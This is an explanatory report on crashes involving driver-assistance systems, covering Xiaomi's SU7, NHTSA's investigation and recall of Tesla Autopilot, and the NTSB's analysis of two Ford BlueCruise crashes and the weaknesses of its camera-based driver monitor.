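| 22:28:17 | The car gave a mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | The car told the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver took over, with the wheel turned 22 degrees left and the brake pedal at 31 percent |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel was turned 1 degree right, with the brake pedal at 38 percent |
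| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hit the barrier |

The last speed that Xiaomi could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h.

By this account, the driver had roughly two to four seconds between the warning and the impact. At 116 km/h, an alert driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds needs 3.8 seconds of warning to stop in time, so even a good response might not have been enough. The driver took over within about a second or two, faster than the average in most takeover experiments, so the response would count as a success if judged by takeover time alone.

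Watching the road might have given the driver more time, because people can often see roadworks from further away than the car's sensors can detect them. The timeline doesn't show where the driver was looking, and it comes from the company that made the system, not an independent investigation. Xiaomi said that the emergency braking on this version of the car responded to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers but not to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. As at Mountain View, where the car hit a concrete barrier, the driver could not count on emergency braking as a backup.

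In September 2025, China's market regulator announced that Xiaomi would recall more than 116,000 SU7s through a software update. It said the highway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle some extreme situations, which could increase the risk of a collision if the driver did not intervene in time.

### What regulators require

China's industry ministry first told carmakers, in April 2025, not to exaggerate what driver assistance could do and to test it properly before releasing updates. That September, the ministry published a draft of a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, which it proposed to bring into force in January 2027. The standard would require cars to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. Victor's experiments suggest that such monitoring would reduce long glances away from the road, but that some attentive drivers would still wait for the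 car to act.

United Nations Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision. Its first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing the car to a stop. It must keep driving in the meantime and react to an imminent collision.

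Ten seconds would be enough for most drivers in the experiments to make a first input, but the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's study took longer, and Schwarz's drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving. At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in ten seconds, so the system can't always detect an obstacle early enough to give the driver that much warning. A Level 3 car must therefore be able to deal with a sudden obstacle itself. In a Level 2 car that remains the driver's job, and the driver may have only two to four seconds, as in the Xiaomi crash.

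## The US investigation of Tesla Autopilot and its recall, 2021 to 2026

NHTSA closed its inquiry into the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect in Autopilot. That inquiry mainly considered whether Autopilot worked as designed. In a much larger investigation from 2021 to 2024, NHTSA also examined whether the design kept drivers attentive, and concluded that Autopilot was defective. Tesla recalled about two million cars before that investigation closed.

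### Crashes at emergency scenes

On 13 August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, because Teslas using Autopilot kept hitting vehicles that had stopped to deal with an earlier accident. It knew of eleven such crashes since January 2018, starting with the fire truck in Culver City. The evaluation covered about 765,000 cars, according to *NHTSA Expands Tesla Autopilot-Related Investigation To 830K Cars* (Loveday, 2022). Investigators later dropped one crash, because the Tesla had hit an unlit car parked out of traffic, and added six others, bringing the total to 16. They also asked twelve other manufacturers for data on their Level 2 systems.

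All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Autopilot was meant for. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), in the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. Forward-collision warnings sounded immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and emergency braking intervened in about half.

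Investigators had detailed data for eleven of the crashes. All eleven cars had detected the driver's hands on the wheel before the crash, but none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no engagement alert before the final minute, and four of those gave none at all during the last stretch of Autopilot use. As in the Mountain View crash, the drivers had mostly satisfied Tesla's engagement check but did not respond to a visible hazard.

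NHTSA also reviewed 191 Autopilot crashes of various kinds. It removed 85 because of outside factors, such as other vehicles' actions, or because the information was inconclusive. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was a driver who did not intervene or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions that the manual warned about, such as rain, ice or an unsuitable type of road. Of the 43 crashes with detailed logs, 37 showed the driver's hands on the wheel in the last second. That figure is weaker evidence about the check, since it would include a driver who looked up and grabbed the wheel just before impact.

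In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, and extended it to about 830,000 cars. The agency now held that a driver's misuse of a system does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. The NTSB had asked NHTSA two years earlier to examine Autopilot in this way.

### The last second before impact

In the 16 emergency-scene crashes, Autopilot gave up control an average of less than one second before the first impact. NHTSA still counted all 16 as Autopilot crashes. Giving up control that late would do little to make a crash pass for a manual one, because the Standing General Order requires a sufficiently serious crash to be reported if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds.

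NHTSA does not say why Autopilot disengaged. The system may have detected a situation it could not handle, or the driver may have cancelled it by grabbing the wheel at the last moment. An average does not show which happened, and it is not evidence that Tesla intended to hide anything.

The figure shows that drivers typically had no usable time to take over once Autopilot disengaged. If the driver of a car travelling at 30 metres per second reacted instantly and braked at 7 metres per second squared for a full second, the car would still hit the obstacle at 23 metres per second, or about 51 mph.

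Autopilot's late release did not cause these crashes. An alert driver travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 3.6 seconds of warning to stop in time, so the chance to stop had usually passed well before Autopilot let go. The driver had to act while the system still appeared to be working. Whether Autopilot was on at impact is therefore very weak evidence of who was controlling the car when the crash became unavoidable.

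### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that by the end of August 2023, investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, they examined video, data recorders and logs in detail. For the other 510, reported through the Standing General Order over the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. NHTSA says the two groups led to similar conclusions, but the evidence for the second is less detailed.

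| How investigators classified the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver inadvertently switched off Autosteer | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: evidence was inconclusive | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
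| Set aside: Full Self-Driving Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed NHTSA's investigation, lists 467 crashes that the agency kept and 489 that it excluded. The agency excluded crashes because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. The 489 also include the 75 crashes involving Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance software. More than half of the reports therefore gave no basis for a finding against Autopilot, which is a good reason not to treat raw counts of reported crashes as a measure of its safety. The exclusions may also have removed some relevant cases, since it was unclear what had happened in 131 of them.

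The 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA kept were all frontal collisions, and they killed 14 people. Such crashes tend to be severe because neither the system nor the driver slows the car, so it hits the obstacle at high speed. NHTSA also lists 49 injuries, but its table counts injuries only for the first batch of crashes.

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the first batch, investigators could work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

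| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

An alert driver at 120 km/h needs about 3.9 seconds of warning to stop in time, so most of the 59 crashes with at least five seconds look avoidable. Whether a driver could have avoided the 42 crashes with two to five seconds depends on the speed and the room to steer around the hazard. For the fastest events, NHTSA claims only that prompt action could have made the crash less severe. NHTSA does not make these distinctions in its closing document, where it says that all 211 frontal crashes left adequate time to "avoid or mitigate" the collision.

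A hazard can also be visible before it is recognisable as one. At Williston, the driver could see the truck before it began to turn across his path. NHTSA doesn't explain when it started measuring the time in such cases, so some of the longer times may overstate how long the driver had to act.

Investigators could identify the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of these, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78 percent, the driver steered that late or not at all. These percentages don't show whether Autopilot slowed drivers' reactions, because drivers who reacted early enough mostly avoided crashing and so weren't in the sample, and NHTSA published no equivalent figures for crashes in manual driving. But together with the visibility times, they make it very likely that many of these drivers were not supervising the car adequately. NHTSA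 adds that they crashed despite meeting Tesla's criteria for driver engagement.

One of the fatal crashes was in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y travelling at highway speed on a rural road struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, much as in Williston in 2016. In March 2023, another Model Y at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the truck, and at least to make the crash with the child less severe.

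The 111 crashes in which drivers inadvertently switched off Autosteer happened differently. If a driver turns the wheel with enough force, Autosteer disengages but the cruise control stays on. The car keeps its speed and following distance but no longer steers, so it will drift out of the lane if the driver hasn't noticed. In 43 of the 55 cases in the first batch, the crash came less than five seconds after the override.

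This is mode confusion, the error that may have contributed to the Airbus crash at Strasbourg. The steady speed makes it worse, because the car still feels as though Autopilot is on. Bainbridge advised that automation should fail in an obvious way, and a car that slowed down when the steering disengaged would give the driver a clue.

In the 145 low-traction crashes, the car usually left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip, typically on a wet road, so closer attention to the road in the last few seconds would probably have helped less than in the frontal crashes. The driver's earlier decision to use Autopilot on a slippery road, against Tesla's recommendations, mattered more, as did Tesla's decision to let the system operate on such roads.

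### Weak checks on a permissive system

NHTSA attributed the pattern to a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on the driver and its permissive operation. Drivers were encouraged to rely on Autopilot because it was easy to switch on, handled much of the driving and worked in conditions it was not meant for. The steering-wheel check did little to keep them supervising. Drivers could therefore overestimate what the car could do, and often discovered its limits only when it failed to respond to a hazard.

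This explanation fits the crash data and also rests on a comparison with other manufacturers. Investigators tested other Level 2 cars on the road and compared the systems by how much control they took, where they worked, how well they detected hazards, how they monitored the driver, how easily they switched on and what they were called. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier".

Autopilot differed most clearly from the systems in the other cars that NHTSA tested in how it responded when the driver steered. In the other cars, lane centering paused when the driver turned the wheel, then resumed on its own. Autopilot resisted the driver's input, and steering hard enough to overcome the resistance switched Autosteer off. NHTSA argued that this design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also fits poorly with a monitoring system that requires regular light force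 on the wheel.

The simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) offers some support. George, Suryana and colleagues had 24 people overtake traffic in a car whose automation would silently steer into the path of a motorcycle unless they intervened. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together. In the other, the automation yielded when the driver turned the wheel, then gradually took over again. Participants said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while subtle guidance that matched their intentions improved it. The participants were students and researchers, the controllers were deliberately simple, and these findings concern how people felt, so they don't establish that Autopilot's resistance caused crashes.

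NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Other makers tended to use words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply that the driver still has work to do. Hart had made a similar point in his statement on Williston.

The comparison covers the systems' design, not their relative safety. NHTSA published no crash rates for the other systems and said it had avoided simply comparing the number of reports, which depends partly on how each company learns about crashes. Tesla could be an outlier in design without having the highest crash rate, and these documents don't show whether it did.

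### What the recall changed

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla in October 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars with any version of Autopilot. Tesla wrote in the filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It delivered the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as remedied by the end of 2025, or nearly 99 percent.

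NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sets out the five parts of the remedy:

| Problem | Change to the software |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that Autosteer has switched off | An option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the control. With this option on, overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention requirements when approaching traffic controls, such as lights and stop signs |
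| Drivers may disengage as soon as they switch Autopilot on | More monitoring in the moments after activation |
| Drivers may disengage later in the drive | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera available |
| Alerts are not prominent enough | Larger text, higher on the central screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

Some of these changes address behaviour that researchers had observed on the road. The third change increases monitoring as soon as drivers switch Autopilot on, which is when Morando and colleagues had found that they began to look down more. The suspension is a tougher version of the lockout that Mueller and colleagues thought deterred misuse. The suspension may have little effect on drivers who have learned to respond to each alert in time and then look away again.

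Since 2017, the NTSB had wanted the software to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The second change still let drivers use it on roads with junctions, but the car would require more attention as they approached one. The recall treated inadequate supervision as the defect, and none of the five changes made the car better at detecting hazards such as a stopped fire truck or a crossing trailer.

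### Did the remedy work?

NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The agency already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an inadvertent steering override. NHTSA listed no injuries.

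A useful remedy would reduce crashes without eliminating them, so twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the update failed. In the last year of the earlier review, investigators had put 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 18 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall would be between four and five a month. But this lower rate does not show an improvement, because the count was preliminary and covered only cars that had already installed the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow a fairer comparison.

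NHTSA had more specific concerns about the design of the remedy. The single-pull option, which was meant to make a loss of steering obvious, was off by default in cars that received the update, so it did not help drivers who never found it in the menu. Owners who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

NHTSA's test centre also covered the cabin camera and compared cars before and after the update. It could not identify any difference in when the warnings began, which suggests that drivers could avoid at least some of the extra monitoring by blocking the camera. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the added monitoring after activation, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

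Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce hydroplaning crashes and high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA asked why the recall did not include them, since they appeared to address problems the agency had raised during its investigation. The updates may have made the cars safer, but leaving them out of the recall let Tesla treat them as ordinary improvements rather than repairs of a safety defect.

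In *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (Krisher, 2024), Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said a driver whose eyes are on the road can still be mentally "a million miles away", a problem that stricter monitoring might not solve. Victor's test-track experiments support her point, since some drivers watched the obstacle and still hit it.

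The query's status in late 2026 is uncertain. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an online listing, still showed it as open in April 2026. Later that month, Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) listed five open federal investigations into Tesla, but not this one. The omission may be an oversight, so it is only weak evidence that NHTSA had closed the query.

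### Misuse or a foreseeable design fault?

Tesla's position has changed little since the Williston crash. It has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and they must be ready to intervene at all times (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). On this view, a driver who stops watching the road has ignored a clear instruction and is responsible for what follows.

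NHTSA found that drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and that Tesla's controls were insufficient to prevent it. A driver can be at fault for looking away, and the manufacturer can also be at fault for a design that makes this easy and likely. Changing the design is an easier way to prevent crashes than changing drivers' behavior, because one software update reaches two million cars.

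"Misuse" also covers quite different kinds of behaviour. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a study in which Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users. Some knowingly got around the hands-on-wheel check, while others used the system in unsafe conditions because they were inexperienced or unclear about its limits. A warning may be a fair response to the first group, but it is a poor response to people who don't realise they are doing anything wrong.

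Mukherjee and colleagues also cite Beckers and colleagues (2022) on people's tendency to blame drivers for crashes of partially automated cars even when the drivers could do little to prevent them. This is a reason to be careful about treating a driver's legal duty to supervise as proof that the driver could have avoided the crash. How far it applies to Autopilot depends on what counts as being able to prevent a crash. In the 59 frontal crashes where the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, an attentive driver would usually have had time to respond. But if most people cannot stay attentive while a reliable system drives, it may be unreasonable to expect them to, even though each crash looks avoidable in hindsight.

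The research supports that argument only in part. In the MIT study, Tesla owners handled thousands of difficult situations without a recorded failure, so drivers could supervise Autopilot much of the time. The evidence is better for the more modest claim that some lapses are predictable across a large number of drivers, and that a manufacturer should therefore plan for them.

On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, the driver of a Model S with Autopilot on bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to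 *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The driver's conduct makes it difficult to put all the blame on Tesla. He knew that he had stopped watching the road, and people also reach for dropped phones in cars without Autopilot. Nobody can establish whether he would have reached for his at that moment if he had been steering himself. The argument about where Autopilot should work is less speculative, because if the software had confined Autopilot to roads without junctions, he could not have been using it when the car reached the stop sign.

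Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' association also supported Tesla, saying the verdict would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving.

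Benavides's estate and Angulo replied that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responded to the argument about innovation by saying that liability gives companies an incentive to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley reported Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

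## Hands-free driving with a camera: the Ford BlueCruise crashes, 2024 to 2026

In hands-free mode, Ford's BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera and works only on certain mapped highways. The NTSB asked six other carmakers for both safeguards in 2017. In early 2024, two drivers using hands-free BlueCruise in 2022 Mustang Mach-Es still failed to respond to cars that had stopped in their lanes. The camera system classified both drivers as attentive, although one had repeatedly looked away. The other appeared to be looking straight ahead.

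### San Antonio

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, on his way home to Houston. BlueCruise was keeping his Ford Mach-E in the centre lane at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Neither the Ford driver nor his car braked or steered before the Mach-E hit the Honda at 74.7 mph. The Honda's 56-year-old driver died, and the Ford driver had minor injuries.

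The Honda driver's blood contained 0.326 grams of alcohol per decilitre, about four times the level at which Texas law presumes intoxication. That much alcohol can make a person without a high tolerance lose consciousness. The NTSB could not establish why he had stopped, but concluded that his impairment could have contributed. Police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver.

The Ford driver had time to avoid the crash. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at his speed. Another driver, probably between 5 and 15 seconds ahead of him, had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, although neither driver remembered seeing any.

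The Ford driver told police that he had been following navigation directions to a charging station. He said he saw "a black thing, and that's about all", referring to the Honda. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the navigation screen.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed as contributing factors the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have resulted from its driver's impairment.

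### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 am on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Roadworks had reduced the speed limit from 55 to 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph, again without braking or steering, and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of the car.

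The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, based on a hospital test three and a half hours after the crash. Another test found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but the laboratory report did not say when the sample was taken, so the result shows little about her condition while driving. Newsday reported that she was later charged with homicide while driving under the influence and that no trial date had been set.

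The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, and perhaps further by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to her relying too much on BlueCruise and misusing it. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise. This crash is weaker evidence than San Antonio about the effects of automation, since a driver this drunk might well have crashed without it.

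It is also less clear how much time she had. The shape of the road allowed a clear view of about 524 feet, or 5 seconds at 71 mph, and an alert driver would need about 3.8 seconds to stop from that speed. But a Hyundai Genesis had been ahead of her in the same lane before its driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. Two seconds before she crashed, her car's sensors were still tracking what was probably the Genesis, by then in the next lane. The NTSB could not determine when it had moved out of the way.

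The NTSB still concluded that the Ford driver had enough opportunity to identify the hazard and start an evasive manoeuvre. The case for this would be much stronger if the driver had been travelling at the 45 mph speed limit. The clear view would then have lasted up to 7.9 seconds, and an alert driver would have needed only about 2.9 seconds to stop.

The car's sensor readings, taken five times a second, show that the combined radar and camera system logged no vehicle ahead from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, although the Elantra was between about 50 and 20 metres away. The system registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. It requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second. Above 65 mph, the cruise control would not have slowed for a stationary vehicle anyway.

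### How the camera monitor works

The camera sits on top of the steering column, facing the driver. From the position of the driver's head and eyes, software works out which of several zones the driver is looking at. The zones include the windshield, the instrument panel behind the wheel, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells. Only the windshield counts as attentive. While BlueCruise is on, the monitor works roughly like this:

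1. If the driver is looking at the windshield, set the timer to zero.
2. If the driver is looking anywhere else, let the timer run.
3. When the timer reaches 5 seconds, show a visual alert and sound a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, show only the visual alert, and add the chime 3 seconds later.
4. If the driver still doesn't look up, sound a continuous alert and add a vibration or other alert the driver can feel.
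5. If that fails too, brake to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if the lane lines are not visible.

A 0.2-second glance forward is enough to reset the timer. According to Ford, the monitor requires a longer look only in unusual cases, such as after it has alerted a driver who was looking at the floor. The monitor is designed to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness.

The San Antonio car recorded where the driver was looking in the five seconds before the crash. The table applies the rule to the glances listed in the NTSB's analysis.

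| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Duration | Timer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 0 |

The driver looked away for 4 of the 5 seconds, but the timer never reached a third of its limit. (If the first glance began before the recording, the timer would have been higher at that point, but it did not set off an alert.) The monitor therefore classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back at the road for 0.2 would spend 96 percent of the time looking away and never get an alert.

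Tesla's steering-wheel check had much the same weakness, because a brief touch satisfied it. Ford's camera measures something closer to attention, but an equally brief sign of attention is enough to satisfy the timer.

A glance of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds is poor evidence that a driver has understood the scene. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues (2019), in which people could usually spot an obvious hazard in less than half a second of video when half the clips contained one. In a study by Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022), people who saw scenes briefly missed 57 percent of hazards when only 1 percent of the scenes contained one. A stopped car on a quiet highway is also a rare hazard.

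The driver probably had a better chance to avoid the crash before the final five seconds. An alert driver needs 3.9 seconds to stop from the speed he was going, but this driver's first recorded look at the road came 3.6 seconds before impact. By then it was too late to stop, though he could still have steered or reduced the force of the crash.

The monitor sounded alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 metres away, twice the distance an attentive driver needs to stop. He presumably looked up briefly, because the alert did not escalate, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again.

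### A stricter rule for the same driver

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, is stricter. The table compares its requirements for a top rating, as the NTSB describes them, with the monitor in the two Fords.

| | Ford's monitor | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long glance away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short glances away | Not added up | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
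| Forward gaze needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated glances |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected in specified positions |

The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's 10-second limit. The NTSB added 4 seconds from the final recording to two earlier glances away that had set off alerts, each lasting 5 or possibly 8 seconds. None of his three recorded looks at the road would have reset Euro NCAP's count.

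That total is a little too high for a 30-second window. The first alert came 29 seconds before impact, after he had been looking away for at least 5 seconds, so most of that glance fell outside the window. Counting only the glance's last second gives a total of 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches Euro NCAP's limit.

Whether the stricter rule would have warned him in time depends on what he did between the recorded glances. If he never looked ahead for two seconds at a stretch, the count would have reached 10 by Ford's second alert, or earlier. But if he looked at the road for two seconds at some point in the 13 to 16 seconds between the first alert and the start of the second long glance, the count would have restarted. The recorded glances after that add up to only 9 to 12 seconds, so the warning would have come in the last three seconds or not at all. If he also looked ahead for two seconds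 after the second alert, only the final 4 seconds would count.

Nobody knows which of these happened, because the car stored detailed gaze data only for the last five seconds and the NTSB could not obtain the records of his second phone. The NTSB thinks his pattern of glances had probably gone on for longer than five seconds, which fits his own account and the earlier alerts. The one stored photograph of him, from two seconds before impact, seems to show one eye closed and the other partly open. He could have been drowsy, but investigators found no evidence of fatigue, and his gaze was on the central screen at the time, so he may just have been looking down.

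Under Euro NCAP's limit for a single glance, the second alert would have come at least two seconds sooner, about 10 seconds before impact. But Ford's alert, at 8 seconds, was already early enough for a driver who then watched the road.

The longer look needed to reset the count may therefore matter more than the earlier alert, because it gives the driver time to see the obstacle getting larger. If the driver had looked at the Honda for two seconds, starting eight seconds before the crash, its image would have grown by a third, compared with less than 3 percent in a 0.2-second look. A two-second rule gives drivers a reasonable chance to notice a stopped car, though some would still fail to brake, as in Victor's experiments.

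### A phone in the line of sight

In the Philadelphia crash, by contrast, the monitor recorded the driver looking at the windshield throughout the last 5 seconds and classed her as attentive with high confidence. It had sounded an alert 26 seconds before the crash, after she had looked away for at least 5 seconds. Adding up glances away from the road would not have helped, because the monitor recorded none in the last 5 seconds.

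A photograph the camera took two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with both eyes open. Her forearms appear to rest on the wheel, and at the top of the picture her left hand holds the edge of a dark rectangular object that resembles a phone.

In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether the monitor could mistake a look at a phone for a look at the road. They put a driver in a parked Mach-E and matched his position to hers in the photograph. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the monitor correctly recorded him as looking at the instruments. When he held a phone there, upright or sideways, and looked at it, the monitor recorded him as looking at the windshield.

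The explanation is mostly geometric. The camera estimates where the driver is looking, but a phone and the road behind it can lie in almost the same direction. The camera was also too low to see the space between the top of the wheel and the windshield, so it could not detect the phone as an obstruction.

The test shows that the driver could have used her phone this way without an alert, but it can't prove that she did. Investigators never obtained the phone. Phone records rule out a call or text message at the time of the crash but would not show app use. She may instead have been looking at the road but too drunk to react. The test involved one man, three inches taller than she was, in a stationary car.

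Euro NCAP's rule might not have covered this case either, because the driver's object seems to have been at the very top of the wheel. The NTSB describes the rule as covering phones held between nine and eleven o'clock or between one and three o'clock on the wheel, below the driver's view through the windshield.

### Mandates and ratings

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The warning systems must track the driver's gaze and warn a distracted driver in manual driving and with partial automation on. Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary, so a manufacturer whose car does badly loses rating points but can still sell it.

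The United States has no such mandate. In March 2024 IIHS published a procedure for rating the safeguards in partial automation, but carmakers have no legal duty to pass its tests. According to the NTSB, the tests check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether someone can fool the hands-on-wheel check, for example with a weight. They cover more kinds of misuse than a simple gaze timer does.

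The NTSB says that both IIHS and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems. A system can do better than its competitors and still miss the behaviour recorded in these two crashes. The two organisations also disagreed about some vehicles, so a buyer's impression could depend on which rating they read.

### Speed and braking settings

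The NTSB also criticised the fact that BlueCruise can be used with automatic emergency braking switched off, which removes a backup when the driver may be paying less attention. Neither driver in these crashes had switched it off.

Speed mattered more in the Philadelphia crash. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control reads speed limits from road signs and map data and adjusts the car's set speed. Drivers could use BlueCruise without this feature, or set the feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph in a 45 mph zone.

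The car in the Philadelphia crash did not record whether the function was on. The NTSB inferred that it was off because the car was going faster than 65 mph, the most the function would have permitted with a 45 mph limit and a 20 mph allowance. This assumes that the camera had read the 45 mph signs. The NTSB thinks it should have, since the signs were clearly visible, and they took priority over the map. If the camera did not read them, the function would have used the map's limit, which was still 55 mph, and permitted up to 75 mph. The car could then have been travelling at 72 mph with the function on.

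The roadworks did not restrict BlueCruise either. The lanes were a foot narrower than standard but still wide enough for hands-free driving, and the system had no rule to slow down or monitor the driver more closely in a work zone. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, drivers could set a speed of up to 113 mph, well above the speeds covered by the forthcoming federal standard on emergency braking.

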